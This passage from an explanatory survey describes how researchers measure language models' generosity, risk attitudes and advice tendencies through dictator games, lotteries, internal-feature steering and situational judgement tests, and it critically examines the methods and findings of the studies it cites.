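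The formula therefore predicts that people give either nothing or half. An average gift of $28 could mean that everyone gives $28, but it could also mean that 56% of players give half and the rest give nothing. Human gifts vary more than the formula predicts. In a review of human experiments that *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) uses for comparison, about 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything and the remaining 42% give some other amount. The people who give everything clearly have some motive other than a dislike of inequality.

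Changing the price of giving helps separate altruism from a concern for equality. Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the dictator game in which each dollar given up was worth $4 or 25 cents to the recipient. In the $4 version, giving up $20 leaves both players with $80, so a player who cares about equality stops there. An altruist who values the recipient's dollar at 60% of its own gives nothing in the ordinary game, where each dollar given up is worth only 60 cents to it, but gives everything in the $4 version, where each is worth $2.40. In the 25-cent version, each dollar given up narrows the gap by $1.25, so even an inequality-averse player gives only if it values narrowing the gap by a dollar at more than 80 cents (β above 0.8).

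### The Social Value Orientation slider

The Social Value Orientation slider, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf published in 2011, varies the price of helping within a single test. Each of its six main items offers nine ways to divide money between oneself and another person. One item runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to the reverse. Another fixes one's own payoff at 85 and lets the other person's vary from 15 to 85. The scorer averages the six amounts chosen for each person and converts the averages into an angle:

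θ = arctan [(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)].

A respondent who always takes the most for itself averages 92.5 for itself and scores within about 8° of zero, depending on its choice in the item where its own payoff is fixed. One who always gives the other person the most averages 70 for itself and 86.7 for the other, for an angle of 61.4°. The standard categories are altruistic (above 57.15°), prosocial (22.45° to 57.15°), individualistic (−12.04° to 22.45°) and competitive (below −12.04°).

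The angle measures how much weight the respondent gives to the other person, but not why. Always choosing the most equal division gives 37.5°, while always choosing the largest total gives between 37.1° and 52.9°, so the two motives can produce nearly the same score. Nine additional items help to separate them. Language models also sometimes favour an option because of its position. A model that always picked the middle option would score about 23° and count as prosocial.

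### Chatbots and human players

Early comparisons suggested that chatbots were at least as generous as people. Ma cites *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, 2024) as one of the studies that found models sometimes behaved more fairly, cooperatively or altruistically than human players.

Later work extended the comparison to other companies' models. MobLab's *How different AI Chatbots Behave* summarises a study that collected 50 responses from the flagship model in each of the GPT, Llama, Gemini, Claude and Mistral families. The models emphasised fair payoffs more than people did. Their choices also clustered in a narrower range of amounts, and their apparent preferences could change between games.

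Each set of 50 responses was drawn repeatedly from one model, which makes the narrow range less surprising. The changes between games cast more doubt on whether a model is fair-minded, because a stable concern for fairness should explain its choices in all of them.

Ma gave the models personas to try to make their choices vary more as people's do. The models were GPT-4o and several open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families, all from 2024. In each trial, a program drew a random age, sex, income, occupation and other characteristics, along with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The two players started with equal sums, and the dictator received an extra amount to share. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. In half of the designs, the dictator could also take money from the recipient. All the money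 was hypothetical.

Most models' gifts still clustered at nothing and at half of the extra amount. This may be partly because Ma discarded any trial in which the model miscalculated the final payoffs, which left 96% of trials for Llama-3.1-70B but only 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The arithmetic is easy when the gift is nothing or half, so the filter may have removed many of the gifts in between. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest share of correct trials and the smoothest spread of gifts, which fits this explanation, but one model is weak evidence.

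Ma then used regression to check whether each feature of the persona and the game affected giving in the direction found in human studies. Llama-3.1-405B matched people on 10 of the 14 features, and GPT-4o on only two. Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity doesn't make it behave like a human.

Changing the situation had much more consistent effects than changing the persona's characteristics. Like people, most models gave more to friends, and eight of ten gave more to strangers they would meet afterwards. Most also gave a smaller share when they could take money, though this partly follows from the rules, because a player who would otherwise give nothing can now go below zero. A higher household income made the Gemma and Llama personas more generous and the Phi and Qwen personas less generous.

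These counts measure how well a model simulates people, and a low count isn't necessarily a fault in an assistant. GPT-4o showed none of the expected effects of the persona's demographic characteristics. Ma suggests that efforts to remove stereotypes from the larger models may have contributed to results like this. The missing effects would be a drawback for a researcher who wants artificial survey respondents, but they might suit someone who wants an assistant to treat rich and poor users alike.

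Ma also asked the models to explain their decisions and counted words associated with compassion and empathy. People are expected to use more of these words when they give more, but no model showed the full pattern. This is weak evidence about how the models decide because, as Ma acknowledges, a model's explanation may be plausible without reflecting the computation behind its answer.

### Predicting how much other people give

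Researchers can also ask a model to predict how people play a game instead of playing it itself. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) collected the instructions and the human players' choices from 106 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. They tested whether four chatbots (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Bard and Bing) could predict those choices.

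None of the models met the benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-4o identified the three main kinds of player: those who keep everything, those who divide the money equally and those who give it all away. Bard and Bing did not. But both GPT models predicted too little selfishness and too much altruism, which Capraro and colleagues call an "optimistic bias".

This bias is in the models' predictions about people and doesn't show how much the models would give. A model could predict that most people keep everything and still give half when it plays. A model's predictions and its own giving might share a cause, such as training that favours pleasant descriptions of human behaviour, but testing that would require the same models to do both tasks. Ma came closer to such a test by having models predict what a person with a given background would do, as well as play as that person. GPT-4o matched the human pattern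 on four factors when predicting and two when playing, so asking for a prediction helped only slightly.

An overoptimistic forecast can do harm even if the model's own choices are admirable. A charity using one of these chatbots to plan a fundraising campaign might overestimate donations, and a user negotiating a deal might trust the other side too much.

### What changes inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal causes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's gifts. They calculated each gift from the model's next-token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and calculated the weighted average. The model's default gift of 46.4% is therefore an average over possible answers. For example, if the only possible answers were nothing and half, the probability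 of giving half would be about 93%.

To find the relevant activity, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features under prompts that described the player as "generous" or "selfish". To avoid relying on one wording, they repeated the comparison with other sums, such as $20 and $128, and other adjectives, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept the features that differed in the same direction every time, then selected the 2,048 with the largest differences (0.024% of all features).

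Zhang and colleagues then kept the "generous" prompt but gave some of the model's features the values recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Changing about 330 features that were relatively more active on reasoning tasks, such as mathematical word problems, lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Changing a similar number of features that were more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, lowered the gift by only 1.0 point. Changing features drawn at random from the rest of the list lowered it by 0.6.

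It's harder to say what the features represent. Zhang and colleagues labelled a feature "fairness" if the words it made more likely included ones such as "split", "equal" or "50", and "self-interested" if they included ones such as "zero" or "minimal". But answers in this game are numbers, so a feature that promotes "50" may represent fairness or may just help the model write the usual answer. Varying the sum partly guards against this, since an equal split of $128 is $64, not $50, but the labels are still weaker evidence than the swapping experiment.

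The results from the other games suggest that "altruism" may not be the best name for what the researchers changed. Pushing the model in the generous direction also raised the minimum offer it would accept as responder in the ultimatum game. An altruistic responder should accept less, because rejecting an offer also hurts the proposer. Demanding more fits better with a preference for equal shares. It also fits a simpler tendency to answer with about half, and so does the rise in trust-game investment to 43.2%. The push barely affected the reasoning puzzles, but that doesn't rule out this tendency, because none of them involved dividing a sum.

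The default choices are puzzling too. The model gave away 46.4% in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back, but invested only 16.4% when the experimenter tripled the money and the other player could return some. An altruist would have more reason to send money in the second case, and so would a selfish player who expected a good return. Inequality aversion explains part of the drop. If the investor expects nothing back, sending $25 leaves both players with $75, so a player who wants equality needs to send less than in the dictator game. Even so, the model's $16.40 is well short of $25, and much less than a researcher would have predicted from the dictator game alone.

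### Charity prompts

Charity tests can measure how much a model would give or which cause it would choose. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) measured how much DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, would give in a conversation with a fundraiser for Save the Children. If the model expressed an intention to donate, the fundraiser asked it to choose between donating $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250, though no money changed hands.

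Before the conversation, they gave the model a one-sentence persona. Some personas stated a political position. Others were the sentences that had most increased the model's score for one moral value, such as group loyalty or avoiding harm, on a questionnaire. The average donations were as follows.

| Persona prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| None | $92.66 |
| Politically conservative | $23.93 |
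| Politically moderate | $79.36 |
| Politically liberal | $95.86 |
| Does not like to cause harm | $88.09 |
| Believes in traditional roles | $97.71 |
| Believes rich and poor deserve equity | $108.07 |
| Believes some people are more important than others | $112.45 |
| Would sacrifice itself for its country | $144.87 |

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign that moral questionnaire scores correspond to behaviour elsewhere. However, the persona prompt caused both the scores and the donations. Serapio-García and colleagues' comparison of inventory scores with social media posts has the same problem. The amounts also make little sense as a ranking of generosity, because the persona who thinks some people matter more than others gave more than the one who dislikes causing harm.

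The conservative persona's average is low mostly because it declined to donate in seven out of ten runs. If the average counts those refusals as zero, the remaining donations averaged about $80, almost the same as for the moderate persona. The persona's politics seems to have had a much larger effect on whether the model donated than on how much it gave. Abdulhai and colleagues note that the result contradicts research showing that conservatives in the United States donate more than liberals, and suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatives.

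*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a model trained on stories would adopt the views of characters from elite universities, and measured this by asking which cause the model would choose. The researchers generated 6,000 short stories in which a character defends a moral position. Half of the characters give priority to future generations and half to people alive today. Details such as a sweatshirt or a branded cup link each character to an elite university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The researchers made three versions of the stories that differed only in the names of the universities, and trained copies of GPT-4.1 on each version.

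They then asked 24 questions that each offered two fictional charities, one focused on the future and one on the present. Because the charities were invented, the model could not choose between them using reputations from its training text. The researchers calculated the score from token probabilities. If the model gives one charity a probability of 30% and the other 10%, the normalised probability of the first is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. This method can reveal a small change that would take many sampled answers to detect, but it ignores the other 60%, which might include a refusal to choose. The researchers also asked 16 open questions about the same moral issues and had another model classify the replies.

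| Model | Future-focused charity | Future-focused open answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training on the stories | 16.3% | 25.2% |
| Universities assigned at random | 69.2% | 27.5% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 44.8% | 21.1% |

The row with randomly assigned universities is the control needed to interpret the others. Its stories supported both positions equally, yet training on them raised the choice of future-focused charities by 53 percentage points. Compared with this control, stories in which elite characters favoured the present lowered that choice. Comparing their 44.8% only with the original 16.3% would wrongly suggest that these characters had taught the model to favour the future.

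The two kinds of question also gave different results about which stories had an effect. On the charity questions, the model trained on future-focused elite characters scored only 2.6 points above the control, while the one trained on present-focused elite characters scored 24.4 points below it. On the open questions, the future-focused model scored 27.3 points above the control and the present-focused model 6.4 points below. The control's own scores may explain some of this, since they left more room to fall on the charity questions and more room to rise on the open ones. Both tests show that the universities mattered, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how strongly each set of stories changed the model's views.

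A model's preference for one charity over another is also weak evidence of how generous it is, because both options help other people and the model gives up nothing by choosing either. For the same reason, the test is useful for studying how a model prioritises causes, which the dictator game does not measure.

### Dividing money that the model cannot spend

A language model's choice to give away $50 of $100 is hypothetical, even when the prompt describes it as real. The model never had the money and couldn't have spent it, whereas a person who makes the same choice in a paid experiment goes home with $50 less.

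The formula for inequality aversion assumes that each dollar kept is worth 1 to the player. If a dollar is instead worth v to the model, its utility is v·s − β(2s − 100), and it splits the money evenly whenever β is greater than v/2. If v is zero, even the slightest preference for equality is enough. An even split therefore shows only that the model's concern for equality is strong relative to its interest in money. It can't show that the model would give up something it values for the sake of equality.

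Indifference to money doesn't fully explain the results, though. A player who had no use for money and wanted to help the recipient could give it all away, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only about half, even with the generous persona. If the model is repeating the standard fair answer from its training text, a dictator game is closer to asking for a stated preference than it looks.

A model's answers in the dictator game may still help predict how it would behave in similar situations, since it can be disposed to share or keep money without wanting any. But in the game the model imagines itself as a beneficiary, which an assistant rarely is. When a user asks how to divide an inheritance or a team bonus, the model is a third party, so testing such requests directly would better show how it handles them.

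Even with people, it isn't clear how well the dictator game predicts generosity outside the laboratory. Ma cites one study that found a modest correlation between choices in experiments and real-life giving, and another that found none. Giving a model a tool for sending money makes the test more realistic, because the model can attempt a payment instead of only saying what it would give. But the model still has no use for the money it keeps, so the payment alone doesn't show a sacrifice.

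## How is a model's attitude to risk measured?

Researchers measure attitudes to risk with lotteries, which are sets of possible payoffs with stated probabilities. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 on average. Someone who would rather have a sure $50 is risk averse, someone who would rather gamble is risk seeking, and someone who doesn't mind either way is risk neutral. To find out how strong the preference is, most tests change the terms step by step until the respondent switches. (Others, such as the Columbia Card Task, measure how far a player pushes its luck over a run of cards.)

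### The Holt and Laury list

The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a widely used list of lotteries in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky option that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In row 1 both options have a 10% chance of their higher payoff, and this chance rises by ten percentage points per row to 100% in row 10.

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, weighted by probability. In row 4, where the chance of the higher payoff is 40%, the expected values are:

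- safe: 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76
- risky: 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60

In row 5 the chance is 50%:

- safe: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80
- risky: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.975

A risk-neutral chooser takes whichever option has the higher expected value, which is the safe one in rows 1 to 4 and the risky one from row 5 on. Making more than four safe choices suggests risk aversion, and making fewer suggests risk seeking. Row 10 offers a certain $2.00 or a certain $3.85, so a respondent who takes the $2.00 has probably misunderstood the task.

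### Turning choices into a number

Expected utility theory explains risk aversion by supposing that people average the utility of the payoffs, not the dollars. One common formula for utility, called constant relative risk aversion, is

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r),

where x is the payoff and r measures risk aversion. An r of zero is risk neutral, a positive r is risk averse and a negative r is risk seeking. (At r = 1 the formula is replaced by the logarithm of x.) If r is 0.5, the utility of x is 2√x. The safe option then has the higher expected utility in row 6, by 2.71 to 2.61, but the risky one wins in row 7, by 2.94 to 2.74. This chooser makes six safe choices. The count only narrows r to a range: six safe choices fit any value from about 0.41 to 0.68, and four fit anything from about −0.15 to 0.15.

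A model that samples its answers may choose differently each time it sees the same row. A random-utility model allows for this by treating the difference in utility as a pull towards one option. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, use the standard form

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[U(risky) − U(safe)])),

where λ is the chooser's sensitivity to the difference. In row 6, with r at 0.5, the difference is −0.10. A chooser with λ = 10 takes the risky option 27% of the time, and one with λ = 1 takes it 47% of the time. The researcher looks for the values of r and λ that make the recorded choices most probable. This takes many different lotteries, because 27% in one row could reflect slight risk aversion with high sensitivity or strong risk aversion with low sensitivity.

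The calculation will produce an r even for a respondent whose choices don't follow the formula. Wang and colleagues therefore warn researchers to check how well the fitted formula predicts a model's choices before interpreting r.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that language models already choose tokens by a rule of this form. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines the odds of choosing one token over the other. If the model must answer with a single letter, the logits for "A" and "B" take the place of the two utilities. Researchers can read these logits directly from an open model instead of inferring them from repeated choices.

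Buchanan and Foster tested seven open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families and five proprietary ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They estimated the proprietary models' preferences from 20 sampled answers per question. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by expected return (μ) and standard deviation (σ), both in per cent. The utility formula was

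V = μ − b(μ² + σ²),

where b measures risk aversion. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. The formula favours B if b is below 0.0043 and A if it is above. Qwen 3 8B, with an estimated b of 0.003, should take B, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, should take A. All 12 estimates were positive, so every model came out as risk averse, and the highest was nearly four times the lowest.

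The models always favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative, and they rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But when the options labelled A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. This bias also affected choices between different portfolios. Among the seven open models, position alone decided 14% of choices between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one, and 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal utility. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the odds between the original two, although it should have made no difference. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in those odds.

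Buchanan and Foster cancelled out much of the position bias by asking every question in both orders. Their estimates of risk aversion (b) still depended on wording. Llama 3.1 8B had a b of 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with a close paraphrase and 0.00015, almost risk neutral, when the prompt listed the same numbers in a compact format. Ministral 3 8B was the most risk-averse model with the main prompt, but its b fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either alternative. Differences this large make it doubtful that the models' attitudes to risk are "innate", and make it hard to rank the models by caution.

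The word is also doubtful because Buchanan and Foster did not compare models before and after post-training. They did fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of b, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and estimated values of 0.00009 and 0.0046 from its answers to new questions. The position bias almost disappeared, partly because the training penalised it. This shows that a developer can set a model's risk attitude for choices between portfolios, but it doesn't show where the original attitude came from.

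Wang and colleagues compared small models before and after post-training. The best utility formula they found predicted 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices before post-training and 94% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. Post-training therefore made the choices more orderly, though a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 reached only 60%. There is less evidence that post-training made the models more cautious. On a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk, Llama's score for risk tolerance fell from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen's from 26.9 to 22.7, but all four scores are in the questionnaire's "average" band.

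### Imitating survey respondents in four cities

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lotteries to test how well models simulate people. They had data from surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka (mostly taxi drivers) and 145 in Nanjing, where the survey used the Holt and Laury payoffs. GPT-4o and o1-mini answered as each respondent, given the person's city, age, gender, education and income. The average values of r were as follows.

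| City | Respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and o1-mini are both more risk averse than people. GPT-4o was more risk averse than the respondents in every city, but o1-mini was less risk averse than those in Hong Kong, which was by far the largest sample.

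These results used English prompts. Song and colleagues also tried Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing, thinking it might suit the respondents better, but all four estimates moved further from the human values. Three of the shifts were small, but GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951. On the Holt and Laury list, a chooser with the respondents' average r would make four safe choices, while one with GPT-4o's r would make five in English and seven in Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest that the models have a poorer grasp of Chinese context because their training was mostly in English. However, the translation also changed the wording, and Buchanan and Foster found large shifts between paraphrases within English. Isolating the effect of language would require several paraphrases in each language.

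The prompts also told the models to focus on comparing expected values, but to give only their choice. GPT-4o therefore had to answer without working anything out in writing, whereas o1-mini, a reasoning model, works through a problem before it answers. This could explain why o1-mini was usually closer to the respondents, even if it understands them no better than GPT-4o does.

### Steering choices from inside the model

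Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed the risk attitude of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by adding a vector to its internal activity, as Blas and colleagues did with personality traits. They found the vector by a different route, starting from the model's own choices:

1. The model chose between two gambles, each with some chance of $0, $50 and $100. The one it chose stayed, and a random new gamble replaced the other. Over 3,000 rounds, the gambles that it kept built up a map of its preferences.
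2. The researchers then showed the model each gamble, asked how appealing it was and recorded the model's internal activity.
3. A regression found the combination of activity that best predicted the preferences on the map. Its coefficients became the steering vector.

Adding the vector made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A second vector, derived by asking the model how much it would pay for each gamble, also worked. A third, based on the difference in the model's activity between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect on choices.

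The main vector also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping, and how it wrote about them. When steered towards risk, the model called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. Rating bungee jumping requires no calculation, so the vector must affect more than the model's arithmetic. But it may not represent risk tolerance specifically. Step 1 records which gambles the model likes, and even a risk-neutral chooser likes a high chance of $100. The vector could therefore make any uncertain prospect look more attractive, or make the model less disapproving in general.

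### Why did the model play safe?

Cautious answers can produce the same r for different reasons. The model may weigh the payoffs correctly and still prefer the surer one, it may make an arithmetic error, or it may have learned a habit of giving prudent advice, which is common in writing about money and which post-training may reward.

Random answers can look cautious. A respondent who tossed a coin on every row of the Holt and Laury list would average five safe choices, one more than a risk-neutral chooser would make. One remedy is to add a second list on which a risk-neutral chooser would make seven safe choices. Random answers would still average five and so look risk seeking on that list, whereas a real preference for safety would raise the count above the risk-neutral number on both lists. Statistical methods that estimate preferences and errors jointly can also help.

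Another remedy is to do the arithmetic for the model. Buchanan and Foster's prompts stated each portfolio's expected return, so a failure to calculate it can't explain why their models were cautious. But the prompts also said the choice was about "your annual financial portfolio", which might well lead a model to repeat standard investment advice.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found signs that difficulty with calculation made older models look cautious. They had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in an imaginary game and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent, and a figure below the gamble's expected value of 10 normally indicates risk aversion. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model could score 9.5. The certainty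 equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The older models came closer to neutrality when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that newer models are more neutral because they compute the expected value and follow it.

Written reasoning doesn't separate the explanations cleanly, though, because it may also lead a model to treat the question as a maths exercise. In Buchanan and Foster's study, it made two of four models less risk averse and the other two more risk averse. Asking for both expected values before asking for the choice would be more informative, because a model that states them correctly and still picks the safer option with the lower expected value has not miscalculated.

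A test can change who receives the payoff while keeping the arithmetic the same. Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a human. Kimi K3's figure fell from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a human, while the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed with the recipient. A habit of giving prudent advice would explain the extra caution for humans, but so would an accurate belief that people dislike risk, since the prompt asked the model to estimate what the person would want. A general preference for safety would not explain the difference.

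Raising the stakes also made several models more cautious. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up for certainty increased from about 5% to about 15%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it increased from roughly zero to 8%. This contradicts constant relative risk aversion, under which multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves choices unchanged, so an r estimated from small sums may not hold for large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned this pattern from human behaviour or from safety training.

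A direct way to test whether a model's caution is meant as prudent advice would be to tell it that the user wants the highest average return and can afford to lose. If the model calculates correctly and still chooses the safer option, it isn't following the user's preference. Mikaelson and colleagues ran a similar test in realistic scenarios by adding an instruction to maximise a stated quantity. In some scenarios, including one on agricultural policy, the instruction caused most of the variation between versions of the prompt, which suggests that the models' caution there depended partly on how they interpreted the task.

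## How are everyday situations turned into tests?

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually describe everyday situations, such as a rumour at work or a sale that ends in five minutes, and rarely lotteries or imaginary dollars. Situational judgement tests, like the earlier one about helping a friend study or getting some sleep, turn such situations into a choice between a few possible actions. Employers and universities have long used these tests to select people, and *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the results predicted real performance well. In that research, people described how they themselves would act, so it gives little assurance that the tests work as well for a model that plays a part or advises someone else.

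### From a questionnaire statement to a piece of advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues call their framework STAR, short for Situational Testing of Advisory Recommendations. It covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. An example from their instructions to human raters shows how a questionnaire statement becomes a test:

1. The starting point is a statement about being future oriented, which counts against impulsiveness.
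2. The researchers rewrite it as advice: a person should be future oriented.
3. Gemini 3 writes a message from a user who could either put some savings towards retirement or spend a year travelling while still young. Investing supports the statement and travelling opposes it.
4. Three people independently check that the user faces a real choice and that the two actions point in opposite directions. One objection is enough to remove the scenario.
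5. The tested model answers in its own words, but in no more than two sentences and with exactly one recommendation.
6. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, sorts the answer under one of the two actions or under neither.

Some statements can't be turned into advice, because it makes little sense to recommend a reflex, such as sweating when anxious, or an ability, such as spotting liars. Taubenfeld and colleagues started with 260 statements and had 155 left after removing these. Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement, and 2,262 of the 2,480 passed the human check. Ten people then chose the better action in each scenario, which produced about 23,000 annotations. The paper's abstract gives 23,000 as the number of scenarios, but that figure matches the number of annotations.

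To test whether the three checkers were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements. Rejections rose from 8% to 87%, and the remaining 13 pairs happened to fit. This is good evidence that the actions bear on the statements, but weaker evidence that they bear on the trait. The checkers would confirm that travelling goes against being future oriented, but someone who saves up for a year of travel and plans it carefully is hardly acting on impulse.

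The judge seems reliable. Its decisions matched the researchers' on all 100 answers they reviewed, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers left out the 4% of answers that it could not place under either action.

### Comparing a model with ten people

The trait-positive rate of a scenario is the share of answers that choose the action showing the trait, such as the empathetic action. For people, it is the share of the ten raters, with a neutral vote counting as half a vote for each action. For a model, it is the share of 20 sampled answers. The distributional gap is the distance between the two rates:

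gap = |rate for people − rate for the model|.

Directional alignment requires only that both rates fall on the same side of 50%. In symbols, with the rates written as fractions,

(rate for people − 0.5) × (rate for the model − 0.5) > 0.

Suppose seven of ten people choose the empathetic action. Three models might compare with them as follows.

| Model's empathetic answers | Model's rate | Gap | Same direction as people? |
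|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 30 points | Yes |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 points | Yes |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 30 points | No |

The first and last models have the same gap, but only the first usually gives the advice that most people prefer. Taubenfeld and colleagues score a model on direction by the percentage of scenarios in which it agrees with people. They count only scenarios where at least eight of the ten raters agreed with each other, so they would leave this one out.

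Both rates come from small samples. Even if the population and the model's answers were both evenly split on a scenario, the two rates would differ by about 15 points on average by chance.

### What 25 models recommended

The models ranged from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 to open models with a billion parameters or fewer. In scenarios where people were evenly divided, a model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its 20 answers on average, whereas tossing a coin for each answer would give about 59%. Many models' splits differed from people's by close to 50 points, the largest gap possible in these scenarios, so chance can't explain the result.

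Models from different companies rarely gave different opinions. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, on average at least 83% of the answers matched the majority answer, however divided people were. With ten coin tosses, the average would be 62%. In an April 2026 summary, they had stressed that even leading models leaned in different directions on contested scenarios, and took this as a sign that different training produces distinct dispositions. The two findings are compatible, since 83% agreement still leaves one or two models in ten that disagree. But the later figure suggests that the differences between models are small compared with what they share.

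The models also chose differently from people in some scenarios where people largely agreed. When eight of the ten raters preferred the same action, the large and proprietary models chose that action in just over 80% of scenarios. The paper's finding that frontier models fail in 15% to 20% of cases comes from this result. When all ten raters agreed, the same models almost always chose the raters' preferred action. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance on the less clear-cut scenarios.

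When only eight of the ten raters agreed, some of the disagreement between the models and the majority may come from the raters. An evenly divided population would produce eight or more matching votes out of ten about 11% of the time, so some of these scenarios are probably more contested than they look. This explanation is much less plausible when the raters were unanimous. In one such scenario, all ten thought that a user with five minutes left to buy a cheap trip to Iceland should first check their savings and work schedule, even if it meant missing the deal, but Grok 4's answer was to book it. Most of the models leaned towards the impulsive action in contested scenarios, although all of them had rated themselves low on impulsiveness.

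Other disagreements are harder to call mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 advised a manager frightened of layoffs to admit that fear to the team, while 90% of raters preferred composure. Gemini 3 Flash advised a user to ignore a colleague's damaging lies in an office where people disliked conflict, while 80% of raters preferred confronting the colleague. A sensible friend could give either model's advice. Directional alignment measures agreement with the majority, whose view is better evidence of a social norm than of what would work out best for the user.

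### Should an adviser reproduce human disagreement?

In their April summary, Taubenfeld and colleagues described the distributional gap in terms of a fairness principle that a model's answers should reflect the variety of human views. In the later version of their paper, they more cautiously treat the gap as a diagnostic and leave open how a model should behave when people disagree.

The change is sensible, because matching the human distribution can make advice worse. Suppose an action is right for 70% of the users who send a particular message, and the model has no information to identify them. If it always recommends that action, its advice is right 70% of the time. If it recommends the action in a random 70% of conversations, that falls to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model with more information about each user can do better than either by varying its advice to suit them.

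The case for variety is strongest when we consider all users together. A model that always recommends speaking up pushes millions of people in one direction, far more than a friend with the same habit could, and given the 83% agreement, competing products would do little to offset it. Random advice would preserve variety but serve individual users worse. It seems better for the model to tell users that people disagree and explain what the choice depends on, which STAR's instructions didn't allow.

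Matching people is a more suitable aim when a researcher wants a model to simulate them. Even then, the gap measures how closely the model matches a particular group. The 550 raters came mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and they judged what would be best in someone else's situation, which may differ from what they would do in their own.

### From actions to values

Whereas STAR builds scenarios to test a chosen trait, *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) starts with ordinary actions and labels the values behind them. It took short descriptions of actions, such as eating food one dislikes, from an existing collection, and GPT-4 turned each into a dilemma. In the food example, a friend has worked hard on a meal, and the guest must decide whether to eat it. GPT-4 then described how each action could go badly, listed the people affected and named the values involved.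 Eating the meal received the label "care", and refusing it received "honesty".

Chiu and colleagues generated more than 50,000 dilemmas this way. They dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301 values, and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics for a final set of 1,360. When a model picks an action, the values labelled on that action count as selected and those labelled on the alternative count as neglected. A value's score is the number of times the model selected it minus the number of times it neglected it, as a share of the total.

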